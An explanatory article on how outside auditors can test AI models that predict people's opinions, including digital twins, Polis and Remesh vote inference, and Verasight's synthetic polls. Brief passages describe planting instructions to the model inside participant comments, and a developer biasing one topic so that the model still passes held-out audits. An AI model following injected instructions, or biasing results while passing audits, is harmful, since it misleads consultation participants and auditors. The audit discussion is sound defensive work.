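# Third-party auditing of models that predict stakeholder preferences

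## What preference-predicting models do and what an outside audit checks

A preference-predicting model predicts how a person or group would judge something they haven't been asked about. It is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, together with prompts that describe the person and ask the question. Researchers and firms have built such models for public consultations on issues ranging from town planning to the behaviour of AI systems. In these consultations, hundreds or thousands of people comment, and no one has time to rate everything the others propose.

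Some of these models are digital twins, each built from one real person's earlier answers to stand in for that person. An auditor can check a digital twin by asking it and the real person the same question. A synthetic respondent is a simulated survey respondent that need not correspond to anyone real. When it doesn't, the auditor can only compare group totals.

The organiser runs the consultation and uses the predictions. The developer builds the model, and sometimes one organisation does both. In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor uses the model checks it, and neither the developer nor the organiser controls the verdict. Few full audits of this kind are on record. Most evidence about the reliability of these models comes from developers' own tests, academic studies and related fields such as opinion polling.

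### One consultation from start to finish

Remesh, a consultation platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, routinely relies on predicted votes. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the process. Participants write opinions in their own words and vote on some of the opinions that others have written. The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, so a model fills them with predicted votes. Remesh then selects the statements with high approval across predefined demographic groups, and a language model condenses them. Experts review the condensed statements, and participants vote on them and rank them.

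On the platform Polis, people agree or disagree with one another's comments. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large Polis conversation can hold thousands of comments while most participants vote on fewer than 100, so over 90% of the table of votes may be empty. A model that fills those cells supplies most of the votes.

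Suppose 1,000 people discuss whether a chatbot should remember past conversations by default. Group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and one person in twenty has voted on the proposal. In group B, 40% would agree. Ten of its members have voted, four of them in favour. For the other 190, the model predicts 65% agreement, perhaps because people in group B combine views that rarely occur together in its training text. In the completed table, support in group B is about 64%, and the proposal goes forward as common ground although most of group B would reject it.

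A deliberate bias could enter at the same point and look identical from outside. For example, the developer could add a sentence to the prompt that describes group B as relaxed about privacy. The organiser could also introduce bias when it draws the group boundaries, chooses the seed statements that start the discussion, or moderates what participants submit.

Participants are unlikely to notice any of this, because each knows only their own opinion and can't see the votes the model predicted for them unless the organiser publishes the predictions. The six members of group B who voted against the proposal would see the published result and think they were in the minority. In the final vote on Remesh, people can reject a bad statement that reached the last round, but they can't bring back a good one that the predictions removed earlier.

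Other designs give predictions even more weight. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes new statements, and predicted ratings help to choose the slate, the short set of statements meant to represent the group's opinions. Each request to predict one participant's rating of one statement is a discriminative query. Revel and Pénigaud call this kind of inference "uninterpretable", which is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) demand that people be able to clearly trace the outcomes of public deliberation back to the process. As partial remedies, Small and colleagues propose publishing the raw and inferred tallies side by side, showing inferred tallies only where the model is confident, and attaching error margins. In the example above, showing four real votes out of ten next to an inferred 64% would at least have prompted a question,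 though ten votes are weak evidence.

### Why anyone wants predicted opinions

Preference-predicting models are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than consulting people. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out an ambitious version of the idea in March 2023 in "A proposal for importing society's values", a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In the Korean version of the post, *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, Leike (2023) begins by complaining that technology companies decide mostly on their own how AI systems should handle contested questions, such as what to tell someone who asks about abortion. One alternative from democratic theory is the mini-public, a small group of randomly selected people who study a question, argue about it and decide. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so although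 it could write a set of principles for an AI system, it could not judge each of the millions of cases to which developers apply them in training.

Leike proposes recording some real deliberations and extrapolating from them. Developers collect questions that depend on values, and people of varied backgrounds deliberate on them, using an AI assistant to look up facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that background. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it and reach an answer through a voting rule or a negotiated compromise. Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT reply that would let a user object and start such a debate. If the simulated panel decided against the reply, the case could go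 to human reviewers.

He offers this as a low-effort approximation and wants people to take part in every important decision. Three months later, Small and colleagues took a stricter position. They accept vote prediction as a way to amplify participants' voices but reject, on ethical and performance grounds, any use of it to replace them.

Leike lists three possible measures for validating the model. The first is the standard training score, which records how closely the model reproduces the participants' words. He expects little from it because it rewards phrasing and misses the spirit of what people value. The second is to have the participants score how well the model represents them. The third, which he considers the closest to the goal and the most expensive, is to run a real mini-public on the same question and see whether the simulated one reaches the same decision. He also wants developers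 to keep checking some results against real people after the system is in use, and to rerun debates with a different simulated panel to see how much the outcome depends on who is in it.

Leike notes that continued checking works only when the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the real deliberation. Yet he counts it as a strength that the system could include the perspectives of subgroups with no living members, which nobody could check against a real deliberation.

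The proposal includes no test results. It would let the public read the debates, except where they involve private information, but it doesn't name an independent body to do the comparison with real mini-publics. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a later commentary, raises the worry that a company that dislikes what an ordinary jury decides might handpick the jury. A model could then imitate its jurors perfectly and still give the answer the company wants.

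### Who checks, and with what tests

Developers routinely check their own models. Fish and colleagues hid some participants' ratings from their model and compared its predictions with them. Small and colleagues gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and had it predict the next one. They found it almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, participants agreed about 90% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the researchers worked at the non-profit that maintains Polis and at Anthropic, the AI company that made the model. They also used mainly open data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and an outside auditor would want to know whether those votes were in the model's training text.

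The organiser of a consultation, or the client who commissions it, can check the model before relying on its predictions. It knows the subject and can ask whether the model suits this particular question, but it has also paid for the tool and may favour one outcome. A third party has neither stake. For its verdict to be credible, it should choose the test questions, withhold the human answers until the predictions are in, and be free to publish a bad result.

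The scope of an outside audit depends partly on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its internal computations. The tests in common use fall into three kinds, all of which need only black-box access.

In a held-out comparison, the auditor keeps some real human answers, called held-out responses, from the model and compares its predictions with them. This can show how far the predictions stray from what people said, but only for the kinds of people and questions in the sample. That limit matters on Polis, where some opinion groups vote more than others, early participants miss comments that arrive late, and the software steers people towards certain comments. The existing votes are therefore not a random sample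 of the missing ones, and a model could predict withheld votes well but missing votes badly. A careful auditor would go back to a random selection of participants and ask them about statements they had never seen.

In a perturbation test, an auditor changes the model's input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. The predicted rating should stay the same if the auditor rewords a participant's opinion without altering its meaning, and should change if the auditor reverses the opinion. The test can expose inconsistent predictions without collecting new human answers, but it cannot establish that a consistent prediction is correct.

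Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, in this case by manipulating its predictions or summaries. For example, a participant might hide an instruction to the model inside a written opinion. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule weaknesses out, because a different attacker, or the same one with more time or access, might have found one.

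### Accuracy, the collective result and steering

Someone who commissions an audit may want to know whether the individual predictions are accurate, whether the collective result is right, or whether someone could steer that result. A favorable finding on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

A common measure of individual accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and human answer, regardless of direction. If a model predicts ratings of 4, 2 and 5 where the participants gave 5, 2 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1. Because the measure ignores direction, a model that predicts everyone's rating one point too high has the same error as a model that is one point too high for half the people and one point too low for the rest, even though only the second model gets the average rating right.

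The collective result therefore needs its own check. In the chatbot example, the model could be right about every member of group A and wrong about only 48 people in group B. It would then score about 95% on the 950 votes it had to predict, well above the 75 to 80% that Revel and Pénigaud cite as the reported accuracy of Remesh's inference, yet it would show a majority of group B supporting the proposal when a majority opposed it. On the other hand, Small and colleagues think that totals may be more accurate than individual predictions, because errors that fall evenly on both sides cancel out. They caution that models may systematically misrepresent participants whose views depart from the usual ideological packages, as in group B, and that these errors do not cancel.

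There is also some doubt about what "right" means for a group, because the winner can depend on the voting rule. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, b beats a by nine points to eight. Both rules are respectable. An auditor can hold the rule fixed and test whether predicted ballots produce the same winner as real ones, which is in effect Leike's comparison with a real mini-public. Whether the organiser picked a fair rule is a political question that the model's accuracy can't settle.

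Steering concerns what the system would do if someone tried to manipulate it, rather than how it performed in ordinary use. A participant could plant instructions in a comment, a developer could edit the prompt, or an organiser could pick the panel. Past accuracy offers little protection against this. A developer who wanted to bias one decision could leave the model's predictions on every other topic unaltered, and the model would then pass any held-out comparison that didn't include that topic.

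## The digital-twin mega-study: how the choice of measure decides the verdict

After a held-out comparison, an auditor must condense thousands of human and predicted answers into a score, and the choice of score can decide whether the model passes. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with the people they model and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between their answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported simulations that predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers. These results can both be right because they use different measures.

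### New questions for an existing panel

The mega-study drew on an existing panel. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, had asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic choices. To make a twin, the mega-study's researchers put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, in the prompt of an ordinary language model and have it answer new questions as that person would. For the main results they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

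Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited panel members back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, misinformation and taxes. 1,784 people took part, and their twins received the same questions. The team preregistered the studies and their 164 outcomes, recording its plan before collecting the answers, so it couldn't drop unfavorable outcomes unnoticed.

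The new questions mattered because a language model's training text may have included famous experiments. One of the 19 studies tested the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The human participants showed this tendency when choosing a green energy plan but not in a classic organ-donation scenario. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in the organ-donation scenario, as the published literature would predict, and none for green energy.

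### Accuracy and correlation

Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the mean absolute error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one point out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, which is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of random numbers.

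| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using all the personal data instead of none improves the result by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The twins didn't significantly beat the model that had only demographic data.

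The study uses correlation to measure whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also have twins that gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation differs from accuracy with two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

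The personal data did help the twins rank people, but the correlation of 0.2 is weak: the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in the human answers. The twins' error in estimating a group's average was about as large as the error you would expect from asking ten people chosen at random.

A better model might improve the predictions only slightly. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models and several settings, and the best correlation was 0.232. It also trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same background data plus up to 650 people's real answers to each question. That program's correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the questionnaires, because five hundred answers about personality and reasoning may contain only limited information about what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm.

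### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They hadn't preregistered this part, so it deserves more caution than the headline figures.

The researchers call the most basic pattern insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented, but by only 0.175 from the answer of the model given no personal information.

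The twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those of the model given only demographic facts. The authors interpret this as stereotyping. In a study of surcharges and hidden fees, for example, the twins of liberal participants exaggerated those participants' support for regulation. The same kind of error could have inflated group B's support in the chatbot example.

The digital twins showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

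The ideological biases matter for consultations about AI because twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts and rated online ad targeting as less intrusive. Their answers also showed more trust in other people and more support for taxes to improve healthcare. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group to which several of the study's authors belong, reports a related "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people make simulated answers more progressive. The evidence on party politics is mixed, however. In a retitled 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues found almost no liberal or conservative lean in their simulations.

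The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same panel with newer models. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model.

### How a model can score 100% and know nobody

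Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. They then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt. The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model chose the same option as the person, was 68.85%.

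Two weeks later the participants answered the questions again and matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency gives the retest-adjusted accuracy, 0.85. This adjustment is fair because nobody should expect a model to predict answers that the person wouldn't give twice.

Suppose 90 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right for 90 of them. Its retest-adjusted accuracy is 90% divided by 90%, or 100%, even though the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Its correlation with the real answers is undefined because its predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

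Another model might predict ten noes and get five of them right. It is wrong about five people who said yes and five who said no, so it also scores 90% before the adjustment and 100% after it, but its correlation with the real answers is 0.44. An organiser who wanted to invite likely objectors to a meeting could use this model but not the other.

Real surveys contain many lopsided questions. According to the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, always choosing the most common answer matches people's responses 59.3% of the time, while people repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a retest-adjusted accuracy of about 75%, without using any information about individuals. The revision uses a slightly smaller set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but 75% is a much better baseline than zero for judging the original 85%.

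### Why 85% and 0.20 are compatible

According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the mega-study's twins reached 71.7% accuracy in the first test of the panel, or about 87.7% of people's consistency on retest. But on the new questions, twins from the same panel had a correlation of only 0.20.

The change of questions could account for some of that contrast. Zhang and Ma of Nanjing University, who didn't help build the panel, avoided this problem by applying several measures to the same answers. Their twins, built with six models, were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate across 17 tasks. Yet most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were indistinguishable from chance.

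Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations across the questions that each person answered, and these were medium to large. They point out that the high correlations in the 2024 interview study are of this kind too. Such correlations are much easier to achieve because people share many preferences. For example, almost everyone will rate "a chatbot should admit its mistakes" above "a chatbot should insult its users". A model that predicts the same two ratings for everybody will match each person's pattern well, but it can't distinguish one person from another.

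The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the results differ. On the General Social Survey, the interview-based simulations beat demographic ones by 14 points of retest-adjusted accuracy, whereas the questionnaire-based twins in the mega-study did not significantly outperform demographic ones. Interviews may reveal more about a person than questionnaires do. Or the General Social Survey may be easier to predict, because its questions are old and well known and because, as Peng and colleagues suspected, the interviews may have covered some of the same topics.

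Park and colleagues have since addressed part of that suspicion. They screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, removed 27 survey items that overlapped, and still got 69.4% accuracy from the interviews. In games with real money, where participants decided how much to share or whom to trust, predictions based on interviews had no lower average error than predictions based on demographics. That is close to the mega-study's result, so the benefit of rich personal data seems to depend heavily on what the model is predicting.

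The revision also repeats several of the mega-study's checks with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the model was given only demographics, its answers agreed with a generic simulation's 75% of the time and with the real person's 61%. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. The same model produced both results, so the personal data must explain the difference. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed a median of about half the gap to human answers, but it left hyper-rationality unchanged.

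This is good evidence that some of the distortions can be corrected, at least on familiar attitude questions. It doesn't replicate the mega-study, which used newly designed questions. Zhang and Ma, who reused existing human answers, don't replicate it either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality questionnaire scores from what those people had written. The predictions often had a low average error but stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

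### When people don't agree with themselves

All these scores treat the human answer as the truth, but *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. In 53 surveys, Jenke and King asked people an identical two-option question twice within minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

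The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have no opinion and answer anyway. Others blame badly written questions. Jenke and King think neither explanation is enough. They rewrote four questions to fix known faults and found no significant change in the stability of answers. They attribute much of the instability to ordinary randomness in human choice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more worried about opinions made up on the spot. In the kind of ratings that developers use to train AI systems, they found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their concern probably applies more to consultations on AI than Jenke and King's reassurance does, because few people have thought about how long a chatbot should keep its memories, while most voters have had years to form a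 view on major policies.

The retest already measures some of this instability. When people change their answers, their consistency falls and the model's adjusted score rises. But the adjustment can overshoot. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying yes 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes will match their answer 80% of the time, so its retest-adjusted accuracy will be 118% (0.80 / 0.68).

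The interval between the tests also matters. For 108 of 131 survey questions, participants in the study by Park and colleagues answered more consistently over two weeks than other researchers had estimated people do from panels with two-year gaps. A developer who waited longer before the retest would probably get a lower human benchmark, and so a better score for the same model.

A retest also misses errors that people repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so looks perfectly consistent, even if the researcher meant something else. A loaded question can also draw the same biased answer twice. To catch these errors, an auditor would have to vary the wording or ask people how they understood the question.

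### Stated wishes and considered interests

An organiser may want to know people's stated wishes (what they would say if asked today) or their considered interests (what they would favour after learning more and hearing other people's arguments). Leike's simulated mini-publics are meant to identify considered interests, but the tests described above compare twins with answers people gave without deliberating.

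The distinction affects how one judges the twins' hyper-rationality. In the study of surcharges and hidden fees by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers showed far more knowledge of the subject, and more support for government regulation, than the participants' answers did. The twins' answers were wrong as predictions of stated wishes. A developer could argue that they show what people would want if they knew the facts, and the researchers suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies.

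That argument needs its own evidence. The twins' extra support for regulation might come from their knowledge, or just as well from the underlying model's ideological lean. Leike's comparison with a real mini-public would help an auditor tell which. The organiser would also have to choose its target before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could describe any wrong prediction as an insight into what people really want.

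### Who built the twins and who tested them

Four of the six people who created the panel's dataset also co-wrote the mega-study, and DAPLab presents both the dataset and the study as its own work. The mega-study is therefore largely a test by developers of their own twins. It is creditable, since they published a poor result and declared no competing interests.

Park and colleagues also tested simulations they had built. Three of them later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The data collection and first analyses predate the company, but the 2026 revision came after its founding.

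Both teams tested a method, which in the mega-study consisted of a questionnaire, a prompt and an off-the-shelf language model. A commercial service may use different data and models, so neither the 0.20 nor the 85% carries over to it, even if it follows the interview method, as Gallup has done. A client would need someone to repeat the comparison on the actual product, using questions like the client's own.

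Outsiders can repeat only part of either study. Peng and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can test a new kind of twin against the recorded human answers, although future language models may learn those answers in training. For privacy reasons, the team withheld the identifiers needed to contact the panel, so only the original researchers can ask the same people new questions. Park and colleagues offer de-identified survey answers to academic researchers on request but haven't publicly released the interviews. Their participants consented only to academic use, which could rule out a commercial auditor.

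## Verasight's synthetic polls: errors on new questions and within subgroups

An organiser who only wants to know how many people support a proposal may not care whether a model can tell participants apart, as long as the totals are accurate. Pollsters have much the same priority, and some firms now market synthetic respondents as a cheap substitute for interviews. Verasight, an American survey company, ran four experiments to test the accuracy of these totals. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes all four and reports small errors on two questions that pollsters ask constantly and larger errors on most of the others.

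### Three attempts with real people's profiles

For the first experiment in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), Verasight polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. Morris then wrote a short profile of each person, covering age, sex, race, education, income, location, ideology and party, and had several OpenAI models answer as that person. On Donald Trump's job approval, the best model's percentages differed from the poll's by an average of 4 points and the worst model's by 23.

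One question was about a newer proposal to limit cities' zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. Among the real respondents, 28% supported the limits, 43% wanted to keep the rules and 29% didn't know. The best model predicted 59%, 41% and 0%, wrongly putting support ahead of opposition. Its errors were 31, 2 and 29 percentage points, for a mean absolute error of about 21 points.

The second experiment added each person's voting record, their opinion of Trump's tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, GPT-5. Together, these changes improved the predictions for the 2026 congressional vote but worsened those for Trump's approval. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) concluded in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* that such additions don't always help and can hurt.

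*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* describes Verasight's third test. In December 2025, the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 adults. GPT-5.2 then predicted the answers to 52 of the questions, on health care, society, education, technology, everyday life and politics. The average error was 14.5 points.

The 14.5-point error is worse than it looks, because the 52 questions had 305 answer options between them and the average option attracted only 17% of respondents. About 43% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones. That share is 14.5 multiplied by the average number of options per question, then halved because each misplaced answer counts twice in the error, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. Verasight had also left out the questions that allowed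 several answers, because the model did so badly on them.

### How THESEUS simulates a public

The fourth experiment was an attempt to give the method its best chance. The team named the system THESEUS and built it in stages.

Verasight started with 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey that supplied their age, sex, race, education, income and location. Because the survey doesn't cover political opinions, Verasight used about 15,000 of its own interviews from May 2025 to March 2026 to train statistical models that predict five traits from a person's demographics: party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances, and main source of news. Each simulated citizen received a predicted value for every trait, which makes them synthetic respondents rather than digital twins.

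GPT-5.4 then estimated, for each profile, the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions, such as a 65% chance of approving of Trump, 30% of disapproving and 5% of not knowing. The team weighted the simulated citizens so that their overall mix matched the census and the interviews, added up the probabilities, and compared the totals with the interviewees' real answers. In one variant, the team also moved the totals halfway towards the model's direct estimate of national opinion. This helped with questions about recent events, but it makes the simulated poll partly an ordinary forecast.

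The design favoured the model because the same 15,000 interviews supplied the political traits, the weights and the correct answers. Few organisers of a consultation would have this advantage.

The other is in the prompt, which Verasight published. It includes target ranges for "don't know" answers and lists Washington DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third parties and deportation as issues many Americans have never considered. Test questions cover all four, so the team evidently wrote the prompt with the test in mind. An outside auditor should withhold the questions until the developer has finalized the prompt.

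### Errors from 1.8 to 12.8 points

The average error across the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The table lists nine of the questions and the share of misplaced answers for each, calculated as above with "don't know" counted as an option.

| Question | Options | Average error, in points | Misplaced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
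| High-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Value for money of operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Statehood for Washington DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Taxes, social spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The two best results came on questions where, according to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in people's answers. A language model therefore has little left to predict once the simulated public has the right mix of Republicans and Democrats, and thousands of published polls have already reported the answers.

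The researchers think the system fails where answers depend on recent news, specific knowledge or unsettled preferences. The Venezuela question fits this explanation because the strike came after the model's training, although it measured awareness of the strike rather than opinion. Deportation and DC statehood fit less well, because both are old issues that divide the parties. The prompt may have contributed to the errors on those two questions by encouraging "don't know" answers where many people had firm views. Sixteen questions are too few to establish why the system fails, but they show that the average error of 6.6 is a poor guide to the error on any particular question.

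### Why more simulated people did not help

Even a real poll of 1,000 people has some error, because a different 1,000 would have answered a little differently. To measure this error, the researchers drew 1,000 of their real respondents at random, compared the result with the full set of interviews, and repeated this 100 times. They call the average gap the sampling floor. An audit that required a smaller error would fail a good poll of that size.

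The standard formula for sampling error gives a similar benchmark. On a question that splits the public evenly, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, and misses by about 1.3 points on average. THESEUS's error was close to that on Trump's approval and the congressional vote, but about ten times as large on Venezuela.

Pollsters can reduce sampling error by interviewing more people. But when Verasight raised the number of simulated citizens from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the extra citizens came from the same model and shared its bias.

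Suppose 60% of the public supports a proposal, but the model tends to put support at 70%. With 500 simulated respondents, the usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 66% to 74%. With 5,000, the range is about 69% to 71%. Adding simulated respondents only narrows the range around the wrong figure, so an organiser should disregard any margin of error calculated from their number.

Combining GPT with Claude also left the overall error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two share many biases. Adding current news to the prompt made most predictions worse because the simulated citizens' answers all moved towards the national picture in the news summary. Asking the model to reason through each profile before answering helped most, reducing the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

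The researchers attribute 3.6 points of the remaining error to the predicted political traits and about 3.0 to the language model. That division is rough, because an error in predicting someone's party doesn't produce an equal error in predicting their opinion on taxes.

### Correct totals from wrong groups

Errors were much larger within partisan groups than for the public as a whole, at 10.4 points among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. The simulated Republicans were less conservative than real ones, and the simulated Democrats were less liberal. Many of these errors cancelled out in the national total.

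If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size support a proposal, and a model predicts 60% and 40%, the model is wrong by 20 points about each group. An auditor who checks only total support will find no error, because the actual and predicted totals are both 50%.

The errors cancel only when the groups are the same size. If the first group makes up 70% of the participants, true support is 62% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), but the model predicts 54% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40). A model that passed its audit on a public evenly split between the groups could therefore fail in a consultation where one group turned out in greater numbers.

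Errors in group-level predictions do more direct harm when the organiser is looking for common ground, as on Remesh. If a statement needs 40% support in every group to go forward, this one would pass based on the predictions even though its real support is below 40% in at least one group.

Other models err in the opposite direction and could hide real agreement between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In Verasight's first experiment, the model estimated disapproval of Trump among Black respondents at 85%, when it was actually 70%. Because errors run in both directions, an auditor can't apply a standard correction and needs human answers from every group that counts in the decision.

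### Better results elsewhere, and who did the testing

Some studies report much higher accuracy. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* cites early work from 2023 in which researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of participants in an American election survey, and its answers correlated with the participants' real answers at 0.90 to 0.94.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) nevertheless recommends trusting such models only where human evidence exists for the specific quantity the client wants to know. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026), a vendor's brochure, advertises a result within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote, which had been public since the election.

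The most detailed favourable evidence comes from Chile. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a respected national survey. The models matched over 90% of individual answers on some questions about trust in institutions. They did far worse on questions about whether democracy is always preferable and where the economy was heading.

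The high scores may be due in large part to lopsided answers. The models did especially well on trust in Congress and political parties, which has long been very low in Chile. The researchers warn that accuracy can mislead in such cases, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls an accuracy figure uninterpretable without a simple baseline. Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting funded the Chilean study.

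Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulated ones fail, and it built the system it tested. Morris has run a monthly national survey with the company since Verasight (2025) announced their partnership. A firm that sells synthetic polls could reasonably object that Verasight had little incentive to build a strong competitor. But Verasight published its prompt and question wording, and it reported the two good results as prominently as the bad ones.

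A separate test supports Verasight's general conclusion. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports an average error of 12 points over nearly 300 questions, using Claude Opus 4.6 and digital twins of Pew's panel members. The twins' estimate of Trump's approval was 46% when the actual figure was 34%, so a familiar question doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Pew also has a stake in the result, since Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, commits it to surveying real people and not modelling synthetic opinion. Neither Verasight nor Pew tested a commercial product.

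### Consultations about AI rules

Many questions in consultations about AI are of the kind these models handle badly. The parties have no well-known positions on how long a chatbot should remember a conversation, and there are few polls a model could have learned from. Pew's twins, for example, put the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres at 3%, when it was 25%.

Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that people chose "not sure" on 16% of opinion questions that offered it, while their twins did so on 4%. An organiser who relied on the twins might conclude that the public had already decided and skip a discussion people needed.

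The auditor should therefore draw test questions from the consultation's own proposals and publish the error for each question. Adding questions about presidential approval or voting intention would lower the average error without showing how accurately the model predicts views on the proposals.

Verasight's figures don't transfer directly to every consultation. On Polis, a model can use a participant's votes on other comments in the same conversation, which may be much more informative than their age and party. But that assumption is worth testing, because including people's views on tariffs didn't reliably improve predictions in Verasight's second experiment.

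### How many human answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to check the predicted support for one proposal by asking a random sample of participants. If the true share of supporters is p, the standard error of the sample's result is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people asked. The 95% margin of error, e, is 1.96 times that. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The auditor then needs 97 people for a margin of 10 points, 385 for 5 points, and 1,068 for 3 points. In the chatbot example, the ten real votes from group B had a margin of roughly 30 points.

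These numbers apply to each group separately, so an auditor who wants a 5-point margin in each of five large groups needs 1,925 people. Small groups need fewer because each respondent is a larger share of the group. For group B, which has 200 members, 132 would be enough.

A sample sized by this formula can also miss real errors. If the model is wrong by exactly 5 points and the margin of error is 5 points, the sample will reveal the error only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Doubling the sample raises the probability of detection to about four in five.

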